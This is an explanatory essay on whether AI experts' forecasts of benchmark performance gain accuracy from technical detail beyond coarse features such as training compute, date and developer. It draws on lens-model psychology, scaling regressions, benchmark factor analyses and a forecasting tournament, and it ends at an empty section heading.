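# Do expert forecasts of AI progress draw on technical detail or on coarse features, and how can such judgements be elicited?

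## What does the question ask, and how could it be answered?

Governments, companies and research groups regularly ask the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) what future systems will be able to do. They assume that someone who understands how a system works can predict its performance better than an outsider can. That may be right, but a few publicly available facts, such as the type of system and how much computing went into it, may be enough to make a forecast about as accurate as anyone can make. If so, the experts' additional knowledge does not improve their forecasts.

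Suppose a company is about to release a new language model, a program that learns from a large body of text and then produces text of its own. Two people forecast its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems marked the same way for every system. Ann knows that the system is a language model and how much training compute it used, meaning the number of arithmetic operations the company's computers performed while the model was learning. Ben knows this too, and has also read the company's technical report except for the results. He knows how the parts of the network fit together, what mixture of web pages, books and program code the model learned from, and which training methods the company used. Ann forecasts a score of 70 per cent, and Ben forecasts 78 per cent.

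Ann is using *coarse features*, the few facts that describe a system without explaining how it works: its type, its scale (usually its training compute) and, if stated, its date and developer. Everything else Ben reads is *technical detail*. The relevant measure is the *incremental accuracy* of that detail, which is how much accuracy it adds, on new cases, to a forecast made from coarse features alone. Comparing their forecasts for one model isn't enough to measure this. If the score is 77, Ben may have been lucky, or he may be a better forecaster who would have beaten Ann without reading the report.

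### Three claims that are easy to run together

The expectation that Ben should do better rests on three claims, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for all.

- *Technical detail predicts performance.* Among systems of the same type and scale, those with certain data or training methods score higher. This is a claim about AI systems, and it could be true even if no human being had ever noticed the pattern.
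- *Experts' judgements respond to technical detail.* Had the report described a different data mixture, Ben would have given a different number. This is a claim about Ben, and it could be true even if the mixture made no difference to the score.
- *The response makes experts more accurate.* Over many systems, Ben's forecasts land closer to the truth than they would have if he had ignored the report.

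Technical detail can predict performance, and experts can respond to it, without their forecasts becoming more accurate. Suppose the quality of the training data matters a good deal and the architecture hardly at all. An expert who adjusts her forecasts mainly for architecture is responding to technical detail, but her forecasts get worse. She might also pick the right detail and adjust too far, or adjust by different amounts on different days. So evidence that training methods explain differences between models, or that experts revise their forecasts after reading more, is not yet a reason to ask experts for forecasts.

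The answer affects how forecasting exercises should be run. If coarse features account for nearly all of what is predictable about performance, a careful generalist with a table of past systems should forecast about as well as an engineer, and the engineer's time is better spent elsewhere. If detail helps only when experts see certain kinds of it, forecasting exercises should show them only those kinds and leave out the rest, which takes time to read and may make forecasts worse. If experts add nothing to a formula with two or three inputs, the formula can replace them, at least for systems that resemble past ones. A formula fitted to language models is little help in forecasting the first system of a new type.

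### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters like Ann and Ben can be compared over many systems by scoring their forecasts. Yes-or-no questions are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ann gives a probability of 0.4 that the new model will score above 75 per cent, and Ben gives 0.7. If it does, Ann's score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 and Ben's is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, Ann gets 0.16 and Ben gets 0.49. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question always gets 0.25.

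The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters expect to score best when they report the probability they believe. If Ben believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives him an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 gives him 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and so on for other percentages. Calibration is useful but easy to achieve. If 40 per cent of new models pass some mark, a person who says 40 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a strong model from a weak one. Technical detail, if it is useful, should help forecasters tell them apart. Correlation measures this ability on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 when forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together exactly, so a forecaster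 who is 20 points too high on every system can still have a correlation of 1 despite being poorly calibrated.

### The lens model

Psychologists have had a tool for this kind of problem since the 1960s. Egon Brunswik's lens model treats a person's judgement and the outcome it aims at as two separate functions of the same cues, the cues being whatever pieces of information the researcher has listed. In 1964 Tucker gave the comparison the form of an equation, which Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used to set clinicians against statistical models of their own judgements:

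$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Let the cues be the coarse features of a set of AI systems. Run two regressions on them, a regression being the weighted sum of cues that fits some quantity best. One regression fits the benchmark scores the systems actually got (the coarse model). The other fits the expert's forecasts of those scores. The symbols then have these meanings:

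- *r* is the correlation between the expert's forecasts and the actual scores.
- *Re* is the correlation between the actual scores and the coarse model's predictions. It measures how predictable the scores are from coarse features (*e* stands for environment).
- *Rs* is the correlation between the expert's forecasts and the regression fitted to those forecasts. It measures how closely she keeps to a fixed rule in the coarse features (*s* stands for subject).
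- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high when she weights the coarse features much as the world does.
- *C* is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers: the part of the actual scores that the coarse model misses, and the part of her forecasts that her own coarse rule misses.

An expert who uses technical detail will depart from any rule based on coarse features alone, so her *Rs* will be below 1. Boredom and haste also push *Rs* below 1, so we need *C* to tell these cases apart. *C* is zero if her departures are noise, and positive if they tend to be upward for systems that do better than the coarse features predict and downward for systems that do worse. A positive *C* means she has valid knowledge beyond the coarse features.

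With the invented but reasonable values *Re* = 0.80, *Rs* = 0.85 and *G* = 0.95, an expert weights the coarse features almost perfectly and applies her weights fairly consistently. If *C* = 0, her correlation with the outcome is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.85, or about 0.65. If *C* = 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.60 × 0.53, which is a little over 0.09, and her correlation rises to about 0.74. The coarse model alone reaches 0.80, so it still predicts better than she does, even though she knows something it leaves out.

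Her knowledge still adds something. The coarse model accounts for 0.80² = 64 per cent of the variation in scores, and her departures from it account for 0.3² = 9 per cent of the remaining 36 per cent. A regression on both the model's prediction and her forecast therefore gives a correlation of √(0.64 + 0.36 × 0.09), or about 0.82. This is a small gain over the coarse model alone, and simply comparing her accuracy with the model's would have hidden it.

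If she always followed her own coarse rule, her correlation would be *G* × *Re* = 0.76, which is better than the 0.74 she gets with her extra knowledge. Her departures from the rule contain some signal and a lot of noise, and on balance they reduce her accuracy. She would need a *C* of about 0.36 to match her own rule and about 0.49 to match the coarse model. An expert can therefore have relevant technical knowledge and still forecast less accurately by using it.

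This pattern also occurs in practice. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, examined emergency-room decisions on 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They treated a physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent intervention, die within 30 days or come back after being sent home. The physicians were right 55 per cent of the time, while a simple risk score computed from nine patient characteristics was right 79 per cent of the time at its best threshold. Yet a statistical test showed that the physicians had information the nine characteristics lacked. Part of the gap was deliberate, since the physicians admitted 86 per cent of patients and so caught 99 per cent of the bad outcomes, while the score caught 73 per cent at that threshold. An AI expert who worries more about missing a dangerous capability than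 about raising a false alarm might raise her forecasts in the same way, and would then look less informed than she is.

### Replacing judges with models of themselves

*G* × *Re* is the accuracy of a regression fitted to the expert's past judgements and then used in her place. Psychologists call this method *judgemental bootstrapping* (it is unrelated to the statistical resampling method called bootstrapping). Fitting the regression requires her judgements and the cues, but no data on outcomes, and she doesn't have to explain her reasons.

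Goldberg tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists who had judged 861 psychiatric patients. Each clinician saw each patient's 11 scale scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnosis. The typical model of a clinician correlated 0.31, and 86 per cent of the models predicted the diagnosis better than the clinician they were based on. When Goldberg built each model from one-seventh of the cases and tested it on the rest, 79 per cent of the comparisons still favoured the model, so the advantage did not depend on fitting and testing on the same patients.

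The typical clinician had *G* = 0.68, *Re* = 0.46, *Rs* = 0.77 and *C* = 0.08. The positive *C* means that clinicians picked up something valid that a weighted sum of the scales misses. On these averages, *C* would have had to be roughly 0.13 to offset their inconsistency. Averaging the judgements of all 29 clinicians removed much of that inconsistency. The pooled judgement had a validity of 0.35, and modelling it did not improve on this (0.33).

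Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gave a good reason to doubt that the models work because they distil the expert's wisdom. He and Corrigan took five data sets and compared the models of judges with models that kept the sign of each weight (higher test scores still counted in a student's favour, for example) but drew its size at random. They also tried equal weights. The figures are correlations with the outcome.

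| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
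| Experimenter-set values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The models of judges beat the judges every time, but random weights did about as well as the judges' weights, and equal weights did better. This suggests that the judges' contribution didn't depend on knowing precisely how much each cue matters. Dawes thinks people are good at knowing which variables matter and whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome, but bad at combining them. He cites a 1972 study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but the individual features they had coded from the slides did predict survival when a regression combined them.

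This result suggests that, in AI forecasting, an expert's technical knowledge might show up in the features she picks out of a technical report but not in the forecast she makes after reading it. Someone who tested only her forecasts would then wrongly conclude that her knowledge was useless.

The row on faculty ratings is closest to the case of Ann and Ben. An admissions committee with fuller information gave ratings that correlated 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, compared with 0.38 for a regression on three numbers (a test score, a grade average and the selectivity of the student's college). But the committee's figure comes from only 23 students, all of whom it had chosen to admit. Including only admitted students narrows the range of the committee's ratings and so lowers the correlation, which makes the result weak evidence that the extra information was useless.

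*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens-model statistics from 78 papers covering 259 task environments. (These figures are from the working paper. The published 2008 version covers 249 environments.) On average across these environments, models of the judges would have predicted the outcome better than the judges did, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.55. *G* averaged 0.81, *Re* 0.79, *Rs* 0.80 and *C* only 0.05. The average for *C* is somewhat doubtful because many of the experimental papers did not report *C*, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero in those cases.

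The averages also hide a difference between novices and experts. In the 200 environments with novice judges, *C* averaged 0.03 and the model's advantage 0.11, compared with 0.17 and 0.01 in the 27 with expert judges. Experts seem to know things outside the listed cues, and this knowledge roughly offsets their inconsistency. They were not more accurate overall than novices (0.49 against 0.56), though their tasks were also less predictable. A later meta-analysis, Kaufmann and Wittmann's *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), excluded studies in which judges received feedback and found a similar pattern across 52 tasks. The model's advantage averaged 0.07 overall, 0.03 for experts and 0.12 for novices. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar flaws, the average advantage rose to 0.23 and the pattern across levels of expertise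 changed. They concluded that there was no clear evidence that expertise matters, so the gap between experts and novices may not be reliable.

None of these judges was forecasting AI. The safest finding to apply to AI forecasts is that inconsistency makes judgements much less accurate and modest extra knowledge often fails to make up for the loss, though the exact numbers may not transfer. There are also few AI systems to fit a coarse model to. Dawes said that fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights on new cases. By that standard, a regression with five coarse features needs 75 to 100 comparable systems.

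### What a positive C can and cannot show

It is tempting to read *C* as a direct measure of technical insight. Two much duller explanations can produce the same number.

One possible reason for a positive *C* is that the researcher left out a coarse feature. Suppose the only cues are a system's type and training compute, but the expert also knows when each system came out. If later systems do better at the same compute, knowing the dates will help her beat the coarse model, and *C* will be positive even if she uses no technical detail. The meta-analysis offers some evidence of this. *C* averaged 0.03 when experimenters gave judges the cue values and 0.13 when judges had to find the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth inferred that the judges in the second group were relying on information the investigators had not listed. This information can be simple. The bleeding score in the emergency-room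 study omits whether a patient takes blood thinners, which Alur and colleagues gave as an example of what a physician might learn by asking.

The other explanation is that the expert uses the listed cues in a way that a linear regression misses. This must be the source of *C* in Goldberg's study, where the clinicians saw only the 11 scale scores. It can also determine whether experts appear to beat models of their own judgements. In the 1970s, Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios, and found that 77 per cent of the officers beat their models. Dawes reports that Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very skewed distributions, rescaled them and refitted the models. After that, 72 per cent of the models beat the officers, so the officers' apparent advantage had come largely from how the ratios were scaled. The same mistake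 is possible with training compute, which varies by many orders of magnitude. If the regression uses raw compute, any expert who thinks in orders of magnitude will seem to have knowledge beyond the listed cues.

Alur and colleagues devised a test that addresses the second explanation. They paired patients who were identical on all nine characteristics, repeatedly swapped the physicians' decisions within pairs at random, and checked how often the swapped decisions did as well as the real ones. Among 1,000 such pairs, both the decisions and the outcomes differed in 44. In 42 of those, the physician had admitted the patient who went on to have the bad outcome. Even a nonlinear formula based on the nine characteristics cannot distinguish two patients who are identical on all of them. However, the test does not rule out omitted coarse features, because a physician who relied on whether patients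 took blood thinners would also pass it.

A high *Rs* can also be misread, because it doesn't show which features the expert actually used. A regression on type and compute could reproduce her forecasts almost perfectly even if she based them on a close reading of training methods, since companies that spend more on compute also tend to use better methods. Hoffman, who brought regression models of judges into wide use around 1960, called them "paramorphic" because they simulate a judge's output without necessarily describing how the judge thinks.

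A cleaner way to test whether detail helps is to control who sees it. In an *information ablation*, researchers give forecasters more or less information about the same cases and compare their accuracy. If they randomly give each forecaster either the full technical report or just two facts, then differences in talent, luck and background knowledge even out over enough forecasters and systems, and the remaining difference in Brier scores is the effect of the report. The full report also reveals the system's date and developer, so the short version has to state them too, or they could explain part of the difference. No experiment that does this with AI experts and scores their forecasts appears to have been published, so most of the available evidence is indirect.

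How much an expert could gain from technical detail depends on how much the coarse features leave unexplained. With *C* fixed at 0.3, combining the expert with the coarse model raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.56 when *Re* is 0.50, and from 0.950 to about 0.955 when *Re* is 0.95. The gain is roughly twelve times as large in the first case, so it makes sense to start by measuring the share of AI performance that type and scale explain.

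## How much of an AI system's performance do its type and scale explain?

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured how well scale explains differences in performance among 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

Their main measure of performance is MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, with scores corrected for guessing. They estimated each model's training compute with the standard approximation 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. They left out reasoning models, which do extra computation to work through a problem before answering. The type of system therefore hardly varies in their data, so the results show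 how much scale explains within one type.

### Compute, date and developer in one regression

A score cannot go above 100 per cent, so the same increase in compute is worth fewer points near the top of the scale than in the middle. To allow for this, Mertens and colleagues modelled the logit of the score (the logarithm of the odds of a right answer) instead of the score itself:

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c\log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

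Here *y* is a model's score as a fraction and *c* is its training compute. *δ* stands for one of three release periods, and *ν* for the developer, which is either one of ten named companies or one of three groups of other developers. *ε* covers whatever compute, period and developer don't explain about a model.

The estimate of *β*<sub>c</sub> is 0.79, which means that ten times as much compute would raise a score of 30 per cent to about 49 per cent, or a score of 80 per cent to about 90. The period effects measure how much the whole field improved at turning compute into performance. A developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match the scores of models from the last period.

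The whole regression explains 53 per cent of the variation in logit scores, which corresponds to an *Re* of about 0.73 in the lens model. Dividing the 53 per cent among the predictors is difficult because they overlap. Large companies tend to train large models, so the regression attributes the variation that compute and developer share to whichever is entered first. A Shapley decomposition handles this by adding the predictors in every possible order and averaging the improvement from each. By this method, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation, and period and developer together explain about 21 per cent. The other 47 per cent is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from the major developers, compute explains 45 per cent and the model-specific part falls to 36 per cent.

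### Two results that seem to conflict

According to the same paper's abstract, compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences among frontier models, the most capable of their time. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short notice from the research group behind the study, repeats the figure. This seems at first inconsistent with the 32 per cent figure.

The two percentages are shares of different quantities. The 32 per cent is the share of the variance in scores across 809 models that compute explains. The larger figure comes from breaking down the scores of two models, the best performer in the first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) and the best in the last (OpenAI's GPT-4.5). For each model, Mertens and colleagues added up the contributions of compute, period, developer and the model's own residual, then calculated compute's share of the total. It was 77 per cent for Llama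 2 70B and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5, which the abstract rounds to "80–90%". This method gives a high percentage for a model that reached the top by using an enormous amount of compute, even if the scores of models with ordinary amounts of compute differ widely.

The percentages also depend on the baseline from which compute is measured. With a baseline of about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, the published coefficients reproduce both 77 and 88 per cent. With a baseline of 10<sup>21</sup>, they give about 62 and 84 per cent. The 88 per cent is therefore not the accuracy of a forecast based on compute.

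The change from one top model to the other is more informative, since it doesn't depend on a starting point. GPT-4.5 used roughly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and the top score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent, an increase of 2.5 on the logit scale. Compute contributed +2.9, which alone would account for more than the whole rise. The field's shared progress contributed +0.7, the developer +0.3 and the model-specific part −1.3.

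That calculation relies on an estimate of GPT-4.5's compute from the website LifeArchitect.ai. When Mertens and colleagues dropped every model whose compute figure came from that site, the best remaining late model was DeepSeek V3, and compute was still the largest contributor. Their table for this check has an error, though. The contributions add up to 1.2, but the stated total is 2.5 and the two scores imply about 1.8. The check therefore supports the claim that compute matters most for the top models, but it doesn't establish compute's exact share.

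A forecaster who expects compute to grow a thousandfold over the next three years can therefore make a fairly good forecast of the best score at the end of that period from compute alone. But compute is almost no help in choosing between two models that were released in the same month and used similar amounts of it.

### Models with the same scale

Mertens and colleagues also measured how much models from the major developers differ after the regression accounts for compute, period and developer. A model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. Given the regression's slope, this is roughly the difference between scoring 35 and 65 per cent. On MATH Level 5, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, the less efficient model would need 186 times as much compute.

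An expert could not predict all of this gap, because some of it must come from errors in the compute figures and from luck in training. In the full sample, much of the variation may also come from fine-tuning (training an existing model further for some purpose). Most of the open models in the data are versions of 211 base models, and each version is listed with its base model's token count. Two versions of the same base model can therefore have the same recorded compute but quite different scores because they were fine-tuned differently. How a model was fine-tuned is a technical detail, but knowing which of many fine-tuned versions went wrong is a different skill from forecasting a large company's next model.

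The developer's name is harder to classify as coarse or technical. Anyone can look it up, which makes it seem coarse, but it predicts performance because it stands in for technical practices, such as a company's data, fine-tuning methods and engineering. DeepSeek got about 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. The developer accounts for 14 to 34 per cent of the variation, depending on which models are in the sample.

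The developer's name is still a coarse feature, because an expert can remember that Microsoft's models do well for their size without understanding why. It is also a limited predictor. OpenAI's estimated effect is only slightly larger than its standard error (0.81 against 0.69), so the company's efficiency is very uncertain. And a developer effect summarises past models, so an expert who knows that a company has just changed its methods has good reason to adjust the prediction.

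### Adding published design details

Researchers can test without human forecasters whether technical detail can predict some of the model-specific variation. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded the architecture and training data of 92 openly available language models from 2019 to 2024. The architectural features included the number of layers and how the network tracks word order, and the data features described the mixture of web pages, code, books and other sources. Many developers do not fully document their data, so Liu and colleagues also had each model generate text freely and used another language model to classify the output.

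Liu and colleagues then compared two predictors of benchmark scores. One used only the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other could also use the design features. Both were sets of decision trees, which can pick up nonlinear patterns. They were repeatedly fitted to two-thirds of the models and tested on the rest. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the benchmarks. The first column of errors is for guessing the median score every time.

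| Benchmark | What it tests | Median guess | Scale only | Scale and design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (five worked examples given) | Academic knowledge | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Lambada | Guessing the last word of a passage | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

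On every benchmark, the design features reduced the error that remained after accounting for scale, by between 3 and 28 per cent. On MMLU, scale removed 8.3 points of error and the design features removed only another 0.4. They helped more on Lambada, where scale removed 7.4 points and the design features a further 2.7.

Most of the useful features concerned data. Models with more code in their training data did better at programming and worse on several language tasks, and a share of 15 to 25 per cent code seemed to balance the two. Architecture choices unrelated to size had small effects. Liu and colleagues checked the findings about data by training small models on different mixtures, and the results mostly agreed. An expert reading a technical report would therefore probably learn more about a model's performance from the details of its training data than from those of its architecture.

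These figures probably overstate the benefit for someone forecasting an unreleased model's performance. The scale-only predictor did not know the date or the developer, so some of the improvement may come from design features that indicate when a model was made or by whom. Some features came from text that the finished models had generated, which isn't available before a model exists. Liu and colleagues also selected features by how much they reduced the error on the same 92 models, which tends to make the larger predictor look more accurate than it is. They repeated the comparison with 50 random splits, but this doesn't remove the problem because the models stay the same.

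Technical detail may also explain more of a model's performance than Liu and colleagues found. They used only the broad features that developers publish, and they studied only base models with a conventional architecture, before any fine-tuning. An engineer inside a company knows far more about a model than the percentage of code in its training data, but no published data set contains that kind of knowledge for enough models to test whether it improves predictions. The tree-based predictors also work only within the range of model sizes in their training data, whereas people usually want forecasts about models larger than any before.

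### General ability and individual tasks

Technical detail might still help a forecaster predict that a model will be good at one thing and bad at another. The more closely scores on different benchmarks correlate, the less it can help. Researchers study these correlations with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for them.

Studies of models' benchmark scores keep finding one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that it accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) uses a related method and reports 79 per cent for a set of frontier models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks, and cites a 2024 result of 66 per cent from 591 models. The number of factors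 is less settled. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70 per cent of the variation, but as many as three are stronger than random data would produce.

Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, an analysis by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, shows the same pattern without a factor model. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so sharing a subject raises the correlation only slightly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removes the general dimension and names what remains after Claude, Anthropic's model family, so even the departures from general ability seem to depend partly on the developer.

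A general factor in performance reflects more than scale. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models in which the strongest factor, labelled comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count, so size leaves about half of the variation in the factor unexplained. The choice of models probably makes the factor look stronger. In a sample covering several years of progress, new models tend to beat old ones at everything, which strengthens the correlations between tasks. These correlations would likely be weaker among models of similar strength.

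In 2022, progress on individual tasks looked much harder to predict than this. Vance's *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022) tested whether the tasks on which one model improved most were also those on which the next, larger model improved most. For DeepMind's language model Gopher, the improvement on a task between a small model and one with 7 billion parameters had no correlation with the improvement between 7 billion and 280 billion. The comparison with DeepMind's later model Chinchilla gave the same result. For Google's PaLM, the first improvement explained only 4 per cent of the variation in the second. Vance concluded that progress on a task might resemble a stock index, which rises over time although nobody can predict each movement.

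Readers objected that many of the tasks had only about 100 questions and so gave noisy scores. Vance replied that noise ought to make the correlation negative. The middle model's score counts towards both improvements, so if that score is too high by chance, the first improvement looks too large and the second too small. But if noise pushes the correlation below zero and the observed correlation is about zero, something else must be raising it, and lasting differences between tasks would do that. Vance thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel so often. Another objection was that each comparison involved a single set of models, so adding tasks provided less independent evidence than it seemed to. Using logits instead of percentages didn't change the result for Gopher.

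Later work has found more regularity, but on a different question. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score attainable with a given amount of compute. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a curve that 98 per cent of existing models fell below, then tested it on models from the following months. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98 per cent. On mathematics, new models kept beating the curve, so the attainable score depended on the date as well as on compute.

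These curves help estimate how good a model with a given amount of compute could be. They are less useful for predicting a particular model, which may score anywhere below the curve. Their stability is also less impressive than it sounds, because a flat line that ignores compute was off by only 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the curves. Zhang and colleagues also found that base models with more compute sometimes score lower than those with less. So the attainable score at a given scale has become fairly predictable on several benchmarks, but Vance's question about which tasks will improve most remains largely open.

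### When the method changes

Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise the attainable score without more compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is probably an example. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the model very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many tasks, including coding and search.

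The explanation is how companies divide their compute between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further to make it more useful. Until recently, developers of most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models, which made additional post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that developers using these methods can match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million.

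OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks that competition left OpenAI too little time, and that OpenAI lacked the data and compute for the necessary experiments.

A forecaster who knew only how much compute was used to train GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would have ranked them in the wrong order. Such an error could be large. For a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute, the regression by Mertens and colleagues would lower the forecast from GPT-4.5's score of 84.6 per cent to about 71 per cent, although the new methods might make up the whole difference. The actual gap in compute between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 is uncertain, and Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks. It also points out that training compute is hard to define if a larger model generates the training data for a smaller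 one.

This case counts against forecasting from scale alone, but not necessarily against forecasting from coarse features, since a system's type is also a coarse feature. A person can recognise a "reasoning model" without understanding how it was trained. By August 2025 the first reasoning models had been public for almost a year, so a careful outsider could have noticed that they did better than other models of similar scale. Forecasting from coarse features is weakest when a method exists but has not yet produced public results. Someone who knew about the method at that stage might have made better forecasts, but the history of GPT-5 doesn't show whether anyone did.

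It is also unclear how far the findings of Mertens and colleagues extend to reasoning models. Their data end five months before the release of GPT-5, and they excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use when answering. Adding the ten back did not change the division of variance, but so few models would be expected to have little effect on a sample of 809. With them included, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though compute remained the largest contributor. A proper test would need data on the compute used at every stage, including answering.

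Scale may become a better guide again as the new methods mature. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning post-training is growing tenfold every four months, a pace that can't continue once this compute makes up a large part of the budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. If companies return to increasing total compute, a regression fitted only to reasoning models might work about as well as the older regression did for earlier models.

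### Questions on which detail has room to help

Technical detail can improve forecasts least when they concern the top score on a broad benchmark after a large, known increase in compute, provided that training methods stay much the same. It can help more in predicting which of two models with similar compute and release dates will do better, especially if they come from the same developer. It can also help more in predicting whether a model will be unusually strong at programming or mathematics for its general level, since the training data can favour one skill over another.

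Questions about efficiency are also promising. A forecaster who is asked how small a model could soon reach a given score has to predict the scale itself, and so would need to know something about how training methods are improving. Over the period that Mertens and colleagues studied, the compute needed to score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell about 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

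Technical detail could matter most in predicting whether a method that has worked in small experiments will also work in a full-sized model. There are no earlier systems of that type to put into a regression, and the available evidence is the experiments themselves.

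## Do AI experts forecast progress better than people without technical knowledge?

If technical knowledge makes forecasts more accurate, people who have it should outperform people who lack it on the same questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, gave a reason to doubt that they would, citing a long-running political science study in which experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolations did. AI might be different, since progress in computer hardware and on several AI tasks had followed regular trends that experts could use. But people without technical knowledge can extrapolate those trends too, so a useful comparison needs to include skilled forecasters from outside AI and a simple extrapolation, as well as the experts.

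### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, brought together 169 people to answer questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. About half were superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitics. The rest were specialists, mostly from universities, research laboratories and think tanks.

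According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated the questions and forecast again. Participants could win prizes for accuracy, and according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers also encouraged them to write explanations that would improve other people's forecasts. The final forecasts of superforecasters and experts are therefore not independent, because the AI specialists had time and an incentive to tell the superforecasters anything useful they knew.

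The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile.

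The groups did differ on the AI questions. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. MATH is a benchmark of competition mathematics, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The last row is about AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they did in July 2025.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
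|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four but did not do well. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 8.6 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.84 and a forecast of 2.3 per cent gets 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

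### Did the experts know more, or only expect more?

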